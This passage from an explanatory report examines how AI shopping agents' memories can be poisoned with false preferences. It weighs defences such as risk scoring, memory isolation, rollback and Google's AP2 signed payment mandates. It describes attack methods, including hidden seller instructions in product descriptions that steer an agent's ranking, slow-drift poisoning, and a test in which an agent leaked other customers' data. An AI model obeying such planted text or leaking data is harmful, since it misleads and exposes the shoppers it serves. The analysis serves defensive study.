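| Signal | Added risk | "Prefers Brand X" |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown or anonymous source | No number given | Perhaps, if the shop is unknown |
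| Wording meant to shape future behaviour | 30 | No |
| A new domain, contact or vendor | 30 | Perhaps, if a brand counts as a vendor |
| Contradiction of an existing entry | 40 | Only if the profile favours another brand |
| A sensitive category, such as payments | 20 | Perhaps, if a brand counts as vendor information |

The system can reject a risky entry, quarantine it, or ask the user about it. If a new entry contradicts a stored one, the system holds it until the user confirms it. This makes sense for a company's official travel provider, where only one answer can be right. But a runner can like two brands, so a strict check would often interrupt her unnecessarily. The check also wouldn't flag a new entry in an empty profile, because there would be no stored entry for it to contradict.

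This is a vendor's proposal, and Forcepoint hasn't measured how many attacks it stops or how many true memories it rejects. The article contains only a short simulation with simpler rules, in which each matched rule adds 25 points, as does a lack of confirmation, and the agent refuses to rely on a memory once its score reaches 50. "Prefers Brand X" would score 25 and pass, and the agent would introduce it as "verified memory". An unconfirmed note that the runner needs good arch support would score 50 and be rejected, because "support" is on the list of words for outside providers. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* adds that scoring makes poisoning harder but doesn't change what the agent treats as true once an entry gets through.

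OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, lists context poisoning as risk ASI06. pkg.go.dev's *guard* (2026), a small open-source package for this risk, bases its trust in an entry on the entry's source because its developers consider language models poor at detecting poison. OWASP's own reference tool, Agent Memory Guard, runs detectors on every read and write. It can allow, redact, quarantine or block an entry, according to *Agent Memory Guard vs Hindsight Memory Defense*, a comparison by Vectorize, the company behind the rival Hindsight. Zorz's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* reports that the tool catches 92.5% of attacks (its recall) and adds a delay of 59 microseconds. Recall doesn't measure how many true memories the tool would block. Detectors that fast probably match patterns, so a false preference written as a plain statement of taste is unlikely to trigger them.

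### Keeping memories apart

Memory isolation limits where a false entry can have an effect, even if no one recognises it as false. The table is based on how the attacks work, not on a test of these designs in a shop.

| Separate stores by | Attacks it blocks | When "prefers Brand X" still passes | Personalisation it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | MINJA, through other customers' sessions | Always, since the runner's own agent read the page | Learning from other customers' successful searches |
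| Site | eTAMP, and preferences planted on one site for use on another | When she shops on the site where the page appeared | She has to mention her wide feet at every shop |
| Task | Text from a forum that takes effect while shopping | When the agent read the page while shopping | Remarks made while planning a marathon don't reach the shoe search |
| Confirmed and inferred preferences | Entries from pages, documents and other agents | When she confirms it, or the system takes the seller's words for hers | Useful guesses from orders, returns and browsing |

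Separation by user is the easiest of these to implement, and Amazon's shopping assistant already does it by profile. It needs some exceptions for families and teams. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes two such systems, Collaborative Memory, which tracks who may access which memories as permissions change, and MAPLE-Guard, which rechecks an entry when it moves from a private store to a shared one.

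Separating stored preferences by site helps less on a large marketplace, where thousands of competing sellers write pages and their content would all go into the same memory store.

The last separation is the best suited to handling a false preference. An agent could let confirmed preferences exclude products and use inferred ones only to choose between products with similar scores. In the running shoes example, Brand Y led by 0.9 points before anyone added the false entry. If all inferred preferences together could add at most 0.5 points, Brand X would rise from 8.2 to 8.7 and still rank below Brand Y, which scored 9.1.

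*Membrane* (2026) offers some support for treating unconfirmed entries this way, although its memory stores a guard model's safety decisions rather than user preferences. When an attacker wrote entries directly into the store, cutting the weight of unvetted entries to 0.1 prevented them from being retrieved. With that weight, the Brand X entry would fall from 0.81 to 0.08, below even the entry about the dog. A legitimate inference that the runner needs wide shoes, based on two returned pairs, would not be retrieved either.

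The agent can use such guesses again if it asks the user a clear question and she confirms them. The survey describes PerMIT, in which the user confirms an exact value for use with a particular tool. The agent would ask the runner whether to use "Brand X" as a search filter, not whether to "update her profile", and she would presumably say no. However, each question takes some attention, and people who see many of them may start to agree without reading. The next section covers purchase approval, a separate safeguard that comes later.

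### Changes too small to notice

A false preference can also develop gradually. In Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, a researcher describes a study conducted with Hadis Karimipour at the University of Calgary. They examined 2,614 simulated sequences of actions by agents with memory under four types of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggers and slow drift. Checks of individual steps could miss slow drift and backdoor triggers until their effects appeared in later interactions. This supports checking over longer periods, but the article gives no success or detection rates to show how well that works, and it doesn't mention shopping.

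A series of pages might first add "likes light shoes" to the runner's profile, then "likes light shoes with foam like Brand X's", and finally "prefers Brand X". A check that compares each profile only with the previous version could accept every step. If it allows a change of up to δ each time, n steps can move the profile by nδ. Comparing the profile with an older version that the runner confirmed would reveal the total change, but it would also flag genuine changes in the runner's taste.

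*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that in delayed attacks in general, the injection looks like an ordinary write and its later use looks like an ordinary read, so no single session contains evidence of both. Coordinated attacks may leave traces in metadata. Deshmukh and Das, in *MemShield*, examine groups of entries for such traces at retrieval, but an attack that uses one product page to create one entry leaves few of them.

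### Deletion, rollback and the copies left behind

Deleting a false entry works well if someone knows exactly what to delete. Gao and colleagues deleted the planted records from the store, repeated the retrieval and asked the model again. Of the answers that had followed the attacker, 96.4% became correct on level 1, 90.5% on level 2 and 93.1% on level 3. But the researchers had planted the records themselves, so they knew all of them, including every part of a level 2 attack. A user who deletes only the part that looks most suspicious may leave other parts that a later attack could complete.

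Finding the poisoned entries is harder for a shop. Yang and colleagues, who tracked persistence and propagation in MemoryDojo, identified the original entries by comparing the memory before and after the session in which the agent read the planted text. A shop that keeps snapshots of the memory could do the same, but only for a session it already suspects. The comparison also misses any copies made in later sessions.

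Restoring an old snapshot also removes the copies. Agent Memory Guard can do this, and it also uses digital fingerprints to detect changes to stored data. A fingerprint wouldn't expose the Brand X entry, because it was saved in the normal way. Restoring an earlier snapshot would remove the entry, but would also remove everything true the agent has learned since. If the runner mentioned her wide feet a day after the agent read the product page, she would have to mention them again.

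Deletion can be more selective if each entry records which entries it was derived from. The system starts with the false entry and marks every entry derived from it, directly or indirectly. The survey on long-term memory describes a version of this for reusable procedures in Zep Agent Skills. If someone deletes a record that supports a procedure, the system withdraws the procedure from search until someone repairs it. Treating preferences the same way would hide doubtful ones temporarily instead of deleting them.

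Even a complete record of parents can miss a link when the false preference leads to a purchase. Suppose the runner accepts the recommendation and buys the Brand X shoes. The shop records the order in its sales system, outside the agent's memory. If the memory manager later reads her order history and infers that she prefers Brand X, the new entry has a real order as its source and no link to the false entry. To prevent this, the shop would have to record which stored preferences influenced each order. It could then keep the order for returns and accounts but stop the agent from treating it as evidence of her taste.

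## Signed purchase approvals in Google's payment protocol

If a false preference gets past every check on an agent's memory, the last chance to catch it is when the agent pays. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 so that shops and payment companies could verify what a person had authorised her agent to buy. The current version, 0.2, came out on 28 April 2026, according to PPC Land, and added support for purchases made while the user is absent. Google also donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards.

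### What the two mandates contain

A mandate is a digitally signed record of what the user allows the agent to do. The signature shows whose key signed the record and reveals any later change. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a Checkout Mandate for the goods and a Payment Mandate for the money. Each can be closed, covering one specific order, or open, setting limits within which the agent may complete an order later.

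| | Checkout Mandate | Payment Mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Main contents when closed | The shop's signed checkout and a hash of it | The same hash, the payee, the amount and the payment method |
| Limits it can set when open | Shops, acceptable products and quantities | Payees, payment methods, price range, total budget, dates and frequency |
| Who checks it | The shop | The credential provider (such as a digital wallet), the card network if there is one, and the shop's payment processor |

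The example in AP2's *Checkout Mandate* includes the product, price, shipping policy and return policy in the shop's checkout. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different code. If C is the signed checkout and H the hash function, both mandates contain

h = H(C)

If someone swaps the shoes or raises the price after the user approves, the checkout no longer matches the hash h, and the shop has to reject the order. The hash also ties the payment to this one order, so a thief can't use the Payment Mandate for another order.

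The agent works out what the user wants and then drafts both mandates. AP2 does not cover the first step, which is the one a stored preference affects.

### With the user present, and in her absence

When the user is present, she approves the finished order. The agent fills a cart, the shop signs the checkout, and the agent passes its draft mandates to a "trusted surface", a screen that runs predictable code and no language model. The screen displays the order, confirms the user's identity, for instance by fingerprint, and signs both closed mandates with her key or the agent provider's key. The wallet checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the shop, which checks the order again before it takes the money.

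If the user won't be present for a purchase, she signs open mandates that set its limits before the agent starts shopping. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the agent must restate its understanding of her request before she signs. The open mandates contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them. When the agent finds an order that seems to fit, the shop signs the checkout and the agent signs the closed mandates with its own key. The shop and the wallet then check the order against the limits the user signed.

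In the documentation's example, an agent has permission to buy one pair of limited-edition gold sneakers in women's size 9 from one shop for up to $200. The permission lasts an hour, and the agent buys the pair for $199.

A shop that isn't sure it can meet the user's needs, perhaps because she named no specific product, can require her to return and confirm. But the shop decides whether to do this, and a shop that benefits from a planted preference has little reason to.

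### A product description that changed the ranking

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested a shopping system built on AP2 with the user present. The paper first appeared in January, before AP2 version 0.2, and describes separate mandates for the user's intent, the cart and the payment. AP2's guide to the newer terms equates the checkout with the old Cart Mandate, so this part of the process has changed little.

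The test system used four agents, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, to handle shopping, the merchant's side, payment processing and the user's credentials. Every trial used made-up data and the same request for basketball shoes to wear outdoors. The researchers ran ten trials without an attack and ten with each of two attacks.

In the Branded Whisper Attack, a malicious seller hides instructions in a product description that tell the shopping agent to rank the product first. The product ranked first in all ten trials with the attack and in none without it. In six of the ten, the ranking clearly contradicted the user's requirements, such as a preferred brand. The researchers report that all the resulting mandates remained cryptographically valid.

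In the Vault Whisper Attack, a malicious user tries to persuade the system to reveal other customers' data. The system revealed such data in two of ten trials, once after accepting the attacker's unverified claim to be someone else. In three more trials, it partly attempted to access the data.

The paper's percentages, 100% and 20%, are imprecise because ten trials are so few. An attack with a true success rate of 74% would still succeed ten times out of ten about once in 20 experiments (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The result also comes from a single request and one older model, and it measures which product ranked first, not what anyone bought. Although the exact rate is uncertain, a seller did change the agent's choice without altering a signature.

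AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* doesn't claim that the protocol prevents this. It assumes that no one can yet reliably prevent prompt injection, and it treats every language model as a potential attacker. If an injection makes the agent choose badly, the user's limits are meant to ensure that the "worst-case financial and logical impacts are strictly bounded".

### What a signature shows about a false preference

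The Branded Whisper Attack works within one session, while the hostile description is in the model's context. Debi and colleagues didn't test stored preferences, so what follows is inference from AP2's rules.

The checks on an order amount to

accept = s ∧ [H(C) = h] ∧ k₁ ∧ k₂ ∧ … ∧ kₙ

Here s is true if the signatures are valid, each k is true if the order is within one of the user's limits, and ∧ means "and". When the user is present, there are no k terms because she approves the order itself. The formula doesn't depend on why the agent chose C. Suppose one runner likes Brand X and another has a false entry recording that preference. If their agents choose the same shoes at the same price, both orders pass. The signature shows that someone approved the cart and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the preference behind it was the runner's own.

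A false preference may be harder to catch at this stage than the Branded Whisper Attack. Debi and colleagues recommend filtering product descriptions for hostile instructions, but when the runner shops in May, the page that planted her false preference is no longer there to filter. The result also looks more natural, because Brand X matches everything the agent has on record about her. A shopper who asked for one brand and sees another on the screen has an obvious reason to object.

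The signed record could even count against the runner in a dispute. AP2's documentation suggests that a card network could compare her complaint with the Checkout Mandate, which would show that she approved Brand X shoes for $115. If the shop delivered that pair, the record would support the shop. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) calls the protocol "no help" in its headline when an agent buys something its user didn't approve. That seems too strong for an order outside her limits, which the shop or the wallet should reject, but fair for an unwanted order within them. In that case, she would probably have to rely on the shop's return policy.

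### A price cap, a named product and an open-ended instruction

How much the limits help depends on the runner's instructions. Suppose her profile contains the false entry "prefers Brand X", the Brand X shoes cost $115, and the Brand Y shoes she would otherwise have bought cost $95. She gives the agent one of three instructions and lets it shop unsupervised.

| Instruction | Limits she signs | What happens to a Brand X order |
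|---|---|---|
| Buy running shoes for up to $120 | One payment of at most $120 | It passes |
| Buy this Brand Y pair when it costs less than $100 | One product, one payment below $100 | The shop has to reject it |
| Keep me in running shoes this year | One payment a quarter, four at most, $400 in total | It passes three times |

The price cap limits her overspending to $25 ($120 minus $95), and here she overspends by $20. The cap doesn't protect her from a poor fit. If the shoes are too narrow and she can't return them, she loses the whole $115. A cap of $100 would have stopped this order, but only because Brand X is the more expensive brand.

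Naming the product gives the best protection because it leaves the agent no choice that a false preference could influence. This works only if the runner chose the product herself. If she says "Buy my usual running shoes," the agent has to look up the product in memory, where a false entry can lead it to the wrong one.

With the open-ended instruction, the false preference can affect several orders. Three orders cost $345, and the wallet should reject a fourth because it would bring the total to $460. AP2's documentation says agents should let users manage active mandates, and it calls notifications important even when the agent acts alone. A message after the first order would give the runner a chance to cancel the other two.

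AP2 has no built-in way to limit purchases to a type of product, such as "running shoes" or "wide fit". The agent can instead list the exact products it may buy, but the false preference can then fill that list with only Brand X shoes. The runner would at least see the list before she signed.

The limits also depend on who checks them. The wallet checks the price, but the shop checks the product, and it may be the shop that profits from the false preference. A dishonest shop could skip the check, although anyone who verified the mandate later, in a dispute, would find the mismatch. (Mistakes could matter too. The documentation's example of a price range gives a maximum of 100.50 in a field meant for whole cents. Software that confused dollars with cents could set a limit 100 times too high or too low.)

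### Checks the agent could add before paying

Final confirmation is the simplest check, but as with ChatGPT's wallet, it works better against unrequested orders than against plausible ones. AP2's sample confirmation screen lists the name, quantity, price and total for a $150 adult Holland Lop rabbit, but doesn't show which other rabbits the agent considered or why it picked this one.

The agent could also show which memories it used. For the Brand X shoes, the screen might show "You prefer Brand X (from a product page, March)", and the runner could delete the entry there. Ordinary software should produce this list from what the memory system retrieved, because a language model asked to explain its choice might leave out the entry that mattered. The list could be too long to read, since Mem0 returns up to 20 facts per request. With the provenance labels from the previous section, the screen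 could show only the entries she never confirmed. Keeping these entries on her device would be better than putting them in a mandate, which would reveal her profile to the shop.

A third check compares the choice with one made without memory. In the notation of the first section, the agent would produce two answers:

y = G(U', R(U', M')) and y₀ = G(U', ∅)

The first uses the entries retrieved for the request U', and the second uses none. If y is Brand X and y₀ is Brand Y, the screen can show both brands and list the entries that caused the difference.

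Comparing the agent's choice with one made without any memory would raise many false alarms, because true preferences are supposed to change the choice. A runner with wide feet doesn't need a warning each time the agent skips a narrow shoe. Leaving out only the unconfirmed entries is more precise. In the running shoes example, this puts Brand Y back in first place while still taking the runner's wide feet into account. The agent should leave out all the unconfirmed entries together, because if the false preference has spread to a second entry, removing either copy alone may change nothing.

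This check requires the agent to do at least part of the search twice. A language model can also give two different answers to the same request by chance, so a single difference proves little. The comparison can't detect the Branded Whisper Attack, because the hostile description influences both answers. AP2 doesn't require this comparison or a display of memories.

### Would a shopper notice?

The studies covered here provide no direct evidence of how often people notice a steered choice. Debi and colleagues didn't show their rankings to shoppers, and none of the agent experiments described earlier asked real customers to approve or reject a poisoned recommendation. The case for final confirmation therefore rests on the untested assumption that shoppers will notice when a choice has been steered.

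Researchers could test confirmation screens fairly easily by giving shoppers a budget and some real needs, then showing them screens for both honest and steered choices. Some screens would list only the product and price, while others would add the memories used or what the agent would have chosen without them. Researchers could then measure how much each screen helps people reject steered orders, and how often it leads them to reject honest ones by mistake.

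Noticing an unwanted product may also not be enough to stop the agent from proposing similar ones. In the shopping benchmark by Yu and colleagues, GPT-5 improved only modestly when a simulated user named the preference it had got wrong. A shopper who rejects the Brand X shoes avoids that purchase, but the agent may propose another pair from Brand X unless she also finds and deletes the memory entry.
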